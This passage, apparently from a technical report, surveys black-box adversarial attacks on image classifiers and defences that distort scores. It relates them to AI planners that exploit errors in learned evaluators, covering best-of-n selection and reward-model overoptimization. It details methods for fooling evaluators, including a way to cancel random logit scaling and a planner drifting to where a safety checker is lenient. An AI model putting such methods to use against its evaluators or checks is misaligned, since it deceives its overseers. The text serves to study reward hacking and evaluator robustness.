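Across 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks, the learned version fooled the classifier within 500 queries on an average of an additional 4.3% of images compared with the better of two hand-designed schedules. At 5,000 queries, the advantage was only 0.4%, so on these classifiers better proposals mostly helped the attack find the same errors sooner.

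The learned rules also transferred to ImageNet. In targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, the original Square Attack still failed on 34.4% of the images after 5,000 queries, compared with 12.1% for the learned version. The network that sets the square size had learned to keep using large squares while they often succeeded, which a fixed schedule can't do.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that learns from scratch for each picture which changes to propose. RIBA trains a tiny network on the changes it has already submitted to predict the score of a new one. It then shifts its proposal distribution towards changes that the network predicts will score highly, making 120 of these adjustments for every query to the real classifier. On CIFAR-10 pictures, RIBA needed 107 queries on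 average, compared with 147 for Square Attack. On ImageNet, RIBA used more queries than Square Attack on average but fewer on the hardest pictures.

RIBA can also submit several changes at once. With eight per round, it needed 24 rounds on average instead of 107, but total queries rose to about 190. A planner that can run many copies of its evaluator in parallel could also use more queries to finish in fewer rounds.

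The argument that ordinary changes are poorly suited to finding errors is weaker for planners that learn which changes to propose. If the factory program learns to favour the kinds of swap that have raised the score, and some of those swaps raised it through evaluator error, it will propose more of them. This can happen without anyone knowing where the errors are or wanting to find them. The size of the effect depends on how much of the past improvement was real. We can't estimate this from the attacks, because none of the score increases they find within the epsilon limit are real improvements.

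### Where random search matches or beats gradients

White-box access usually makes a search stronger, but there are exceptions, including some of the classifiers that are hardest to fool. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Researchers measure the result by robust accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure.

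Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on two adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits. Many teams had already tried to break both, mainly with white-box attacks and no limit on computing time. On the first classifier, from Madry and colleagues, the best previous attack had lowered robust accuracy to 88.13%, and Square Attack lowered it to 88.25%. On the second, trained with a method called TRADES, Square Attack lowered the record from 93.33% to 92.58%. This took up to a million queries per digit, split into 50 separate runs of 20,000.

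The advantage is much larger when gradients are misleading. A classifier's score can be almost flat around an input, or covered in small bumps, while falling steeply a little further away. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps along the true gradient and can get stuck on such a surface. Small bumps affect Square Attack less because it compares the scores of pictures with large differences in many pixel values.

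The Madry classifier has this property when the limit is on $\ell_2$ distance, for which it was not trained. With a limit of 2.5, a single run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced its robust accuracy to 2.4%, while a hundred runs of PGD left it at 36.0%. PGD alone would have suggested that the classifier resists attack on more than a third of the digits. Two other score-only attacks were less effective than Square Attack, with SimBA leaving a robust accuracy of 75.8% and the bandit attack 32.4%.

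Andriushchenko's team found the same pattern in a defence that averages a classifier's answers over many points around the input. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% under PGD but only 0.4% under Square Attack. So an evaluator can look safe when tested with full access to its weights and still have errors that a simple search can find from scores alone.

Adversarial training can still protect a classifier against random search. Krone and colleagues attacked a strong, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with both RIBA and PGD, and each attack succeeded on only 18 of 100 pictures.

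On two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, Tariolle and Yger found that Square Attack succeeded on 56% to 70% of 50 pictures and SimBA on 22% to 28%. With one of these classifiers, attacks on most pictures either succeeded within 100 steps or had still failed when they reached the query limit, and only nine or ten pictures fell in between. For a classifier like this, multiplying the query limit by ten may add very few successes, and an average query count is a poor measure of how safe it is.

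### Results on newer classifiers

Square Attack still works on undefended classifiers. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) used it as a baseline on ResNet-50 with the original limits. It succeeded on every picture with an average of 74 queries, almost exactly the earlier result. With only 1,000 queries allowed, Javeri and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.47% on ResNet-50 and 97.90% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that relates patches of a picture to one another instead of sliding filters across it.

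Results on transformers help show how far the prior knowledge in the squares and stripes extends. Krone and colleagues found that the attack needed a median of 31 queries on Inception v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16. They attribute the difference to the striped start, which Andriushchenko's team had designed for convolutional networks. The attack still succeeded on 99.9% of the pictures, and its average number of queries was slightly lower than on Inception v3. On this evidence, a poorly matched start raises the number of queries needed for easy pictures but does not protect the classifier.

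Some newer classifiers are somewhat harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues compared five classifiers and found that most attacks needed more queries relative to their success rate on ViT-B/16 and on ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, than on ResNet-50 or VGG-19. They rank Square Attack best among the random-search methods, but attacks that also use a second classifier as a guide now do better overall.

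The attack in *STROKE* (2026) covers about 2% of the picture instead of altering all of it. It reached high success rates within a few thousand queries on several classifiers, including recent designs such as ConvNeXt-B and the transformers Swin-B and DeiT-B/16.

All these classifiers use designs published between 2015 and 2022. The 2026 results therefore confirm that standard research models still have the weakness, but they do not measure it in the large general-purpose models now used for many image tasks.

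### Search without a starting image

Every attack described so far stays close to a real photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, instead used an evolutionary search to produce images from scratch, keeping those that a classifier scored highly for some class. People could not recognize the resulting images, but the classifiers labelled them with near certainty.

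This experiment is closer to an unconstrained planner than Square Attack is, because Nguyen's team set no epsilon limit and allowed any image. A search for a high "penguin" score could in principle have produced a picture that looked like a penguin, which would have been real value. Instead, it produced an image that scored highly because of an error in the evaluator.

One likely reason is that recognizable pictures are extremely rare among all possible images, and random changes seldom lead to one. A planner that starts from workable schedules and makes workable changes has a much better chance of finding real improvements. The classifiers were also unusually vulnerable because they had to divide their confidence among a fixed list of classes, with no option for a picture that showed none of them. An evaluator that rates plans on an absolute scale can give a meaningless plan a low score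 if its training included enough bad plans for it to learn the difference.

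## Searching with yes-or-no answers or degraded scores

A service can return only a label, or it can round or distort its scores. These measures make misjudged inputs harder to find, but attackers have found ways around most of them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, call label-only access the "hard-label" setting. Most small changes to a photograph don't change its label, so the labels don't show an attacker which changes bring the image closer to being misjudged. A tiny change can flip the label near a decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes, so hard-label attacks make most of their queries there.

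### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective attack on ImageNet classifiers to use only their predicted labels. Most score-only attacks start from the original photograph and change it until the label flips. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original while keeping that label.

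For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise. For a targeted attack, it is a photograph of the target class, such as a Dalmatian if the attacker wants a picture of a cat labelled "Dalmatian". The attack then repeats three steps:

1. It moves the image sideways in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original photograph.
2. It submits the result. If the wanted label has gone, it returns to the previous image and tries another direction.
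3. If the label is still there, it moves a little towards the original and submits again. It keeps the new image only if the label survives this move too.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is almost flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should keep the label, because half of all directions lead to each side of a flat surface. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer than half keep the label, and lengthens it when half or more do. It also lengthens the step towards the original after frequent successes and shortens it after frequent failures. The attack has converged when the step towards the original has shrunk almost to zero.

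Brendel and colleagues compared the result with three white-box attacks. The table gives the median, over 250 photographs, of the mean squared change in colour values. Colour values range from 0 to 1, and the table's figures are in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Attack | Access | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | White-box | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | White-box | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
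| Carlini and Wagner | White-box | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | Verdict-only | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack produced smaller changes than the Carlini and Wagner attack on all three classifiers, even though it used only labels. On ResNet-50, the typical change was about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store.

The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to find such small changes on ResNet-50. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran the network 16,000 times and computed 16,000 gradients, while DeepFool needed 7 runs and 37 gradients. But most of the Boundary Attack's queries went to shrinking a change that people already could not see. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people would clearly recognize the image as a cat and see no trace of the Dalmatian that the classifier still reported.

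Attacks that use only verdicts can also get around defences that hide the gradient. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its gradients are close to zero, and the fast gradient sign method failed completely against it. The Boundary Attack still worked on distilled networks, but it made larger changes to the images. The median squared change was 17% larger than without distillation for MNIST digits and about 2.3 times as large for CIFAR-10 pictures.

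### Estimating a direction from verdicts

The Boundary Attack chooses its sideways steps at random and learns little from the ones that fail. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the verdicts near a boundary to estimate which direction leads away from it. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends the method to classifiers with random outputs, describes each round as follows:

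1. The attack runs a binary search on the line between its current image and the original. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary and repeats. For an image with 150,528 colour values, reaching the prescribed precision takes about 26 queries.
2. From this boundary point, it tries many small random shifts and records which ones keep the wanted label.
3. It combines the answers into a direction and moves that way, further into the region with the wanted label. The next binary search then brings it back to the boundary, ideally closer to the original.

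To combine the answers, let $u_i$ be random directions of length 1, and let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the shifted image has the wanted label and $-1$ if it does not. In its basic form, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x + \delta u_i)\, u_i .$$

This is the NES estimate with a yes-or-no verdict on each direction in place of a measured difference in scores. It loses little accuracy. If the image lies exactly on a flat boundary and $n$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions $d$, the cosine between this estimate and the true direction is about $0.80\sqrt{n/d}$, compared with $\sqrt{n/d}$ for NES. Matching the NES estimate therefore takes about 1.57 times as many directions. But NES makes two queries per direction and HopSkipJump makes one, so at the boundary verdicts are as informative per query as NES's scores.

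The difficulty is reaching the boundary and staying there. A random shift of length $\delta$ runs almost entirely along the boundary and moves only about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ perpendicular to it. If the binary search has missed the boundary by much more than that, every shifted input gets the same label, which gives the attack no information. HopSkipJump therefore sets $\delta$ to $\sqrt{d}$ times the search's tolerance, so that a typical shift moves about as far perpendicular to the boundary as the search could have missed it by.

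*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack and needed smaller changes. Later attacks improved considerably on HopSkipJump. In *Triangle Attack* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries for each of 200 photographs and counted an attack as successful if the root mean squared change was at most 0.05. Against ResNet-18, HopSkipJump succeeded on 51.0% of the photographs and the Triangle Attack on 94.0%. Against Inception v3, the rates were 14.0% and 81.5%.

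The Triangle Attack uses the geometry of triangles, rather than a gradient estimate, to pick its next image, and it searches only among smooth patterns of change. When Wang and colleagues let it search among all pixel changes, its success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 94.0% to 17.5%, so prior knowledge about images is at least as useful here as in score-only attacks. The attack also fooled a commercial classifier from Tencent on 17 of 20 pictures within 500 queries. For untargeted attacks on classifiers like these, hiding the scores seems to raise the number of queries needed from dozens to hundreds.

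### What missing scores cost a targeted attack

Less informative outputs hinder targeted attacks much more. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with three amounts of information, each time changing each colour value by at most 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Photographs | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
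| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, but sees only the top label and its probability. The attack starts from a picture of a gibbon, because while the top label is "panda", the attacker can't tell whether a change has raised the "gibbon" score. It then alternates between blending in as much of the panda photograph as it can while the top label stays "gibbon" and using NES to raise the "gibbon" probability again. This takes about 4.3 times as many queries as the attack with full scores.

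Removing the probability as well multiplies the number of queries by about 54. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a measure of how often the label stays the same under random noise. The attack makes 50 copies of the current image, adds slight random noise to each and counts how many the classifier still labels "gibbon". The share is about half for an image on the boundary of the "gibbon" region and rises to all 50 as the image moves further inside, so NES can use it in place of the score.

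The 50 copies account for almost the whole increase, since 50 times 49,624 is about 2.5 million. The substitute is also imprecise, because a share measured on 50 copies has a standard error of up to 0.07. It is useful only very close to a boundary between labels. The noise changes each colour value by at most 0.001, so if a flat boundary were more than about 0.002 away in $\ell_2$ distance, all 50 copies would get the same label and there would be no slope to measure.

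Even so, the attack succeeded on 90 of the 100 photographs. A planner could make 2.7 million queries in seven and a half hours if each evaluation took a hundredth of a second, but would need more than 300 days if each took ten seconds.

### Rounded scores

Security engineers faced a similar problem with biometric matchers, which compare a face or fingerprint with a stored record and return a match score. In a hill-climbing attack, a program submits an artificial face and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that raise the score, until the matcher accepts the face. This attack resembles a planner more than most attacks on image classifiers do, because it tries to raise a single number and doesn't have to start close to a real example.

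BioAPI, an early standard for biometric software, advised developers to return match scores only in coarse steps, so that small improvements would not show. In 2004, the engineer Andy Adler showed that a modified hill-climbing program could still reconstruct face images from rounded scores. The program made one part of the image worse to bring the score close to the edge of a step, where a small improvement elsewhere would change the rounded score.

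Verdict-only attacks show why rounding scores is a weak defence. Suppose a matcher rounds its scores to the nearest 0.1. If the true score is 0.420, a gain of 0.003 doesn't change the reported score, but if it is 0.449, the same gain changes the reported score from 0.4 to 0.5. At each rounding threshold, a searcher can test small random changes and use the results to estimate which direction raises the score, as HopSkipJump does at a decision boundary. A score rounded to ten steps gives the searcher a series of these thresholds to cross, while an accept-or-reject answer gives only one.

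### Scores distorted on purpose

Two defences published in 2026 preserve the top label but distort the scores. One is Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues proposed. It multiplies all the logits by a random factor $m$, drawn anew for each query. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, so the scaling changes the ratio between any two class probabilities from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^m$.

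If "panda" has a probability of 0.70 and "gibbon" 0.20, the ratio is 3.5. Multiplying the logits by 0.5 shrinks the ratio to about 1.9, and multiplying them by 2 raises it to about 12. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, but an attacker who compares two images can't tell whether the ratio fell because of the image or because of the factor.

The table shows success rates and the average number of queries per successful attack on ResNet-50, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The SignHunter attack estimates only the sign of each gradient entry.

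| Attack | No defence | Factor between 0.5 and 10 | Factor between 0.5 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3%, 1,406 queries | 57.8%, 2,572 queries | 56.9%, 2,651 queries |
| Bandit | 99.6%, 428 queries | 54.2%, 433 queries | 27.5%, 21 queries |
| Square Attack | 100%, 74 queries | 59.6%, 188 queries | 48.5%, 14 queries |
| SignHunter | 100%, 314 queries | 24.5%, 84 queries | 21.4%, 104 queries |

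These are large reductions, but an attacker who knows about the defence can submit each image several times and average the answers. On CIFAR-10, with a factor between 0.5 and 10, averaging ten answers per step raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%. A separate run with 100 answers per step reached 74.1%.

An attacker should also be able to get around the defence without averaging, though Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this. The defence multiplies every logit in an answer by the same factor, so the factor cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. Suppose the logits are 6 for "panda", 4 for "gibbon" and 1 for "lemur". "Panda" leads the other two by 2 and 5, and the ratio of those leads is 0.4. If the defence triples all the logits, the leads become 6 and 15, and the ratio is still 0.4. A search that pushes this ratio below zero makes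 "gibbon" overtake "panda". This method needs at least three class scores, so it would not work on an evaluator that returns a single number.

Gradient Confusion, the defence that Javeri and colleagues proposed, uses the classifier's own gradients rather than chance to choose false scores whose slope points away from the direction an attacker needs. It cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.9% to 33.8% on the transformer ViT-B/16, and the bandit attack's from 87.1% to 35.7% on ResNet-50. It also makes the scores much less trustworthy. On ImageNet, it changed the class probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, which amounts to moving 29 percentage points of probability to the wrong classes.

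Javeri and colleagues also tested two versions of Square Attack designed to defeat defences, using the same transformer. The first averages ten answers per step and succeeded on 24.0% of images. The second, Pendulum, reverses direction when it has made no progress for a while, and it succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8%, so the tests provide little evidence about how well an attacker who knows how Gradient Confusion works would do. Averaging can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same image, so it only multiplies the queries.

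Pendulum was also a poor match for Gradient Confusion, because Dashtbani and colleagues had designed it for an older defence that makes the score rise and fall like a wave. Against that older defence, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. An attack built specifically for Gradient Confusion would be a much better test.

The explanation for Gradient Confusion's success is also incomplete. Javeri and colleagues found many angles near 50 degrees between the false slope and the true one. A step 50 degrees off the best direction still makes 64% of the progress of a perfect step, and the NES attack succeeded with estimates about 89 degrees off. The false scores probably also create low points where the search gets stuck before the label changes, which the angle alone would not show.

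Neither defence protects against an attacker who ignores the scores and uses only the top label. Dashtbani and colleagues say this about their own method, and it follows for Gradient Confusion because that also preserves the top label. The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the Triangle Attack would receive the same answers as they would without the defence.

### How many yes-or-no queries an attack must make

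The results so far show how many queries particular attacks need, but a better attack might need fewer. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many yes-or-no queries any attack must make. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the right answer for every input and the classifier's training algorithm. It lacks only the training sample and any random choices made during training.

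The adversary asks up to $q$ questions of the form "does the classifier put $x$ in class 1?" and may use earlier answers to choose later questions. It must then choose a single rule $p$ that moves every possible input by at most $\epsilon$. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which an adversary with white-box access could make the classifier err. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ that lets some adversary cause errors on at least half that share, for at least 99% of the classifiers that training might produce.

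Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on this number. Let $\kappa$ be the permitted probability of failure, which is 0.01 in the definition above. For any fixed rule $p$, let $P(p)$ be the probability that training produces a classifier on which $p$ reaches half of the adversarial risk. Then

$$q \;\geq\; \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{\sup_p P(p)} .$$

Here $\sup_p P(p)$ is the value for the best single rule. A series of $q$ yes-or-no answers can take at most $2^q$ different forms, so the adversary can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. If each rule works on at most one classifier in a million, the adversary needs at least 990,000 rules to cover 99% of the classifiers, and therefore at least 20 questions.

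The same count gives a weaker bound for scores. A score between 0 and 1 with four decimals has 10,001 possible values, as many as about 13 yes-or-no answers can distinguish, so the bound on the number of queries is about 13 times lower.

Głuch and Urbanke worked out the bound for two artificial tasks. In one, the data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class, and the classifier gives every point the label of its nearest training example. An attack that comes close enough to the damage possible with full white-box access needs a number of queries proportional to $m$, the number of training examples. Each point's label depends only on nearby examples, so a query reveals almost nothing about labels elsewhere. Attacking a classifier that separates the segments with a straight line would take only a constant number of queries, because two binary searches locate the line.

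In the other task, the data lie on two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier is a small network that squares its internal values. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about $d^2$ numbers to describe. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attack needs at least on the order of $d$ queries, but they prove this only for a simplified model in which the errors form a single, randomly rotated cap of the sphere. For real networks with a constant error rate, the bound is a conjecture.

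They also proved that, under certain conditions, more accurate classifiers require more queries. In an earlier experiment on the spheres with $d = 500$, a trained network had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, yet small changes could make it misclassify half of the inputs. Even with the most favourable constant, the theorem guarantees only about 64 queries for such a network.

These bounds count the queries needed to do widespread damage across a distribution, so they don't protect an evaluator against a planner that acts on one plan at a time and goes wrong if it finds a single exploit. On the two segments, an adversary might need many queries to map half of the errors but only a few to find one. The bounds also depend on the adversary not knowing the classifier. If training involves no random choices, an adversary with the training sample can reconstruct the classifier without any queries.

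### Blurring the scores that a planner uses

Defences for image classifiers can distort scores because most users need only the top label. A planner needs the scores themselves, because it chooses between plans by comparing them. Random Logit Scaling keeps the classes within one answer in order but scrambles the comparisons between answers that a planner makes. Gradient Confusion would be just as harmful, because a slope that leads the search away from higher scores to avoid exploits also leads it away from better plans.

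A simple model illustrates the problem with adding noise. Suppose that true value and evaluator error vary independently and normally across plans, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$, and that the designers add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_N$. If the planner picks a plan whose noisy score is $c$ standard deviations above average, the expected gain in true value is

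$$\frac{c\,\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2+\sigma_N^2}} ,$$

and the expected evaluator error is the same expression with $\sigma_E^2$ on top. Noise lowers both by the same proportion. With $\sigma_V = \sigma_E = 1$ and $\sigma_N = 2$, each falls by 42%. The planner becomes less likely to pick an exploit only in the sense that it becomes worse at picking anything, and searching through fewer plans would have the same effect at a lower cost. If the noise is new for each query, the planner can also average it away.

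Adding noise to the schedule might help more than adding noise to its score. The factory program could rate a schedule by its average score over many small random variations, much as the label-only attack counts how many noisy copies keep a label. A schedule that scores highly only because of one precise arrangement would then lose its advantage. But Square Attack almost completely defeated a classifier defence that averaged answers in this way.

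Replacing scores with yes-or-no verdicts could help more, depending on what the planner does with them. Suppose one schedule in ten is good enough and one in 10,000 is an exploit that scores higher than any honest schedule. A planner that scores 100,000 random schedules and picks the highest will almost certainly choose an exploit, since it will see about ten of them. A planner that takes the first schedule the evaluator accepts will choose an exploit about one time in a thousand, but it will usually get a good schedule rather than the best one.

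This protection largely disappears if the planner also has something else to minimize. Suppose the factory program must cut maintenance hours as far as a learned safety checker allows. It removes hours while the checker accepts the schedule and restores some when the checker rejects it. The Boundary Attack works the same way, but it minimizes distance from the original photograph instead of hours. Some of the schedules with fewer hours may really be safe, whereas the altered photographs are all misclassified because their correct label never changes. But the program can cut the most hours where the checker is too lenient, so it will tend to end up there even though it never sees a score.

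## Choosing the best of many samples compared with step-by-step search

Developers of language models often use best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ independent answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one to show the user. Adaptive search can exploit an evaluator's errors far more than best-of-$n$ does with the same number of queries, though in practice the difference depends on how well it uses those queries.

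### How strongly best-of-n selects

An option's percentile $u$ is the chance that a single draw from the planner's proposal distribution scores below it. The chance that all $n$ draws fall below percentile $u$ is $u^n$, so the highest-scoring draw's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$, which never exceeds $n$. Best-of-100 therefore makes no option more than 100 times as likely as it was under the proposal distribution.

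The usual measure of selection pressure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

For 10,000 draws it comes to 8.2, or 11.8 bits with logarithms to base 2. Each further doubling of $n$ adds about one bit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers on language models had treated it as exact. Suppose a model gives just two answers, each half the time, and the evaluator prefers one of them. Selection can at most make the model always give the preferred answer, a divergence of 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is accurate when each option is so rare that the planner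 is unlikely to draw it twice, as with long texts or detailed plans.

For exploits, a simpler calculation is enough. If a share $p$ of the draws are exploits that outscore everything else, the planner acts on one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n ,$$

which is close to $np$ while $np$ is small. With one exploit per million draws, a planner that draws 10,000 options picks an exploit about 1% of the time, and one that draws a million options does so 63% of the time. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. All that matters is how often the proposal distribution produces exploits.

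### The optimizer's curse

Even without any exploits, the winner's score is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by estimates such as expected profit. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, unbiased error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Whoever chooses by these estimates should therefore expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

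Real differences in value between the options reduce the expected disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction of a simulation error raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 when the three true values lie one standard deviation apart. In that case, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values lie three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

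*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) explains a standard remedy, which is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, shrinking noisier estimates more. In the earlier example from *Goodhart's Curse*, five of the ten actions are worth \$10 and have an estimation error of \$2, while the other five lose \$20 and have an error of \$100. Their true values average −\$5 with a standard deviation of \$15. A reliable estimate of \$12 shrinks only to \$11.70, but an unreliable estimate of \$100 shrinks to −\$2.69, so the agent now picks a good action.

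The calculation requires the size of the error for each option, which an evaluator that returns a single number does not supply. If the errors are equally large for all options, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their ranking, so the planner picks the same option as before but has a more realistic idea of its value.

One way to estimate the missing error sizes is to measure how unfamiliar an option is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) borrows random network distillation, which trains one network on familiar data to imitate a second network whose weights are random and fixed. Where the imitation is poor, the option is probably unlike the familiar data, and the planner lowers its score. The paper proves that this penalty improves on plain best-of-$n$, but only in a simplified setting with linear or small two-layer networks. It describes the setting as an aid to intuition, not a realistic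 model of language.

### A worked example of adaptive search

An adaptive search can reach much larger errors with far fewer queries. Suppose that an option consists of 10,000 numbers, and that the planner draws each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the evaluator error is linear,

$$E(x) = w \cdot x, \qquad \lVert w \rVert = 1 ,$$

so it rises by 1 for every unit of distance in the direction $w$, which the planner does not know. Leave true value out for the moment, so that the score consists only of error.

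A random option then has an error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best of 10,000 draws has an error of about 3.9.

Suppose the planner instead uses 101 queries to estimate the slope. It scores the starting point, which is all zeros, and then takes one small step from there in each of 100 directions at right angles to one another. From the differences in score, it can calculate the part of $w$ that lies within those directions. On average, that part has a squared length of 100/10,000, or 0.01, so its length is about 0.1. A typical random draw lies at a distance of 100 from the starting point. If the planner moves the same distance along its estimated slope, the error reaches $100 \times 0.1 = 10$.

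A standard normal draw exceeds 10 with probability about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, so independent sampling would need about $10^{23}$ draws to match what the adaptive search achieved with 101 queries and one move.

Measuring $k$ directions in this example gives an error of about $\sqrt{k}$, while the best of $n$ independent draws gives slightly less than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Measuring 15 directions is therefore enough to match the best of 10,000 draws.

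The example favours adaptive search in several ways. The slope is constant over the whole distance of 100, whereas a real evaluator's slope varies. The scores have no noise. The planner may also propose any point, including points that its proposal distribution would practically never produce. A limit on distance from the starting point alone would not exclude the final option, because it is no further out than an ordinary draw.

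Leaving out true value makes the result look worse than it is. Suppose true value is also linear, with the same slope as the error but in an unrelated direction. The best of 10,000 draws then gains about 2.7 in both true value and error, and the adaptive search gains about 7.1 in both. The adaptive planner overestimates its plan by more, but the plan is also better. A harder search does damage only where true value levels off or falls while the error keeps rising, for example because a schedule can't save more hours than the factory works.

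### Errors that are rare but close

Serious errors can lie close to a plan even when its designers draw many random variations of it and find almost none. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a simple geometric model, in which a flat boundary divides the space of inputs in two and the evaluator errs on everything beyond the boundary.

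Add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of an input. If the noisy input crosses the boundary with probability $p$, the boundary lies at the distance

$$t = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(1-p) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The noise itself has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, but nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary.

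For an image with 150,528 colour values, the noise has a length of about $388\sigma$. If it causes an error 1% of the time, the nearest error is $2.3\sigma$ away, or 1/167 of the noise's length. If errors are 10,000 times rarer, occurring once in a million tries, the distance only roughly doubles, to $4.8\sigma$, or 1/82 of the noise's length. An evaluator can therefore pass a very large random test and still have errors close enough for a search to reach easily if it moves in the right direction.

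A search guided only by scores still needs nearby points to score differently, so being close to the boundary helps much less if the score is flat up to it.

### How many bits an exploit needs

Two alignment writers argued online about a planner that can sample only sensible options. One proposed sampling 10,000 pictures from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest, and bet that all five would be pictures of faces. The generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture, so the classifier rarely scores a strange one. But the same writer agreed that searching all possible images for the highest score would turn up adversarial examples.

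The other writer answered that choosing among 10,000 pictures applies about 14 bits of selection. The exact figure is $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, because selection can make any one picture at most 10,000 times as likely. The 11.8 bits calculated earlier are the average over winners. If it takes $b$ bits to make the generator produce an adversarial example, a planner can safely use a little less than $b$ bits. The writer conceded that $b$ might be so large that the method is fine in practice, but neither writer had a figure for it.

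The two positions are compatible because an exploit that needs $b$ bits occurs about once in $2^b$ draws. One that needs 20 bits occurs about once in a million draws, so best-of-10,000 will select it about 1% of the time. An error of 10 in the linear example needs 77 bits, which no practical amount of independent sampling will supply. The first writer's bet is good if the generator produces high-scoring non-faces much less often than once in 10,000 pictures, and people could check that by looking at a sample of its output. A frequency of one in a billion is much harder to check, and it starts to matter for a planner that makes thousands of such choices.

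Reaching a given error takes far fewer draws if developers retrain the generator after each round so that its new draws centre on the last winner and vary as much as before. In the linear example, each round of 10,000 draws then adds about 3.9 to the error, which passes 10 in the third round. Without retraining, reaching that error would take $10^{23}$ draws instead of 30,000. The process as a whole is an adaptive search, even though each round is ordinary best-of-$n$ selection.

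### Measurements with language models

In an early experiment from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021), a language model wrote many solutions to each school mathematics problem and a trained verifier picked one. Accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then began to fall. Cobbe et al. suggested that larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

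Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the whole curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and its verdicts served as both the true value and the training data for smaller reward models. When the smaller models chose by best-of-$n$, the gain in true value followed the curve

$$\sqrt{D}\,\big(\alpha - \beta\sqrt{D}\big) ,$$

where $D$ is the divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. The gain peaks at $\sqrt{D} = \alpha/2\beta$ and would return to zero at four times the peak's divergence. Since $D$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, that takes an enormous number of extra draws, so the decline under best-of-$n$ is slow.

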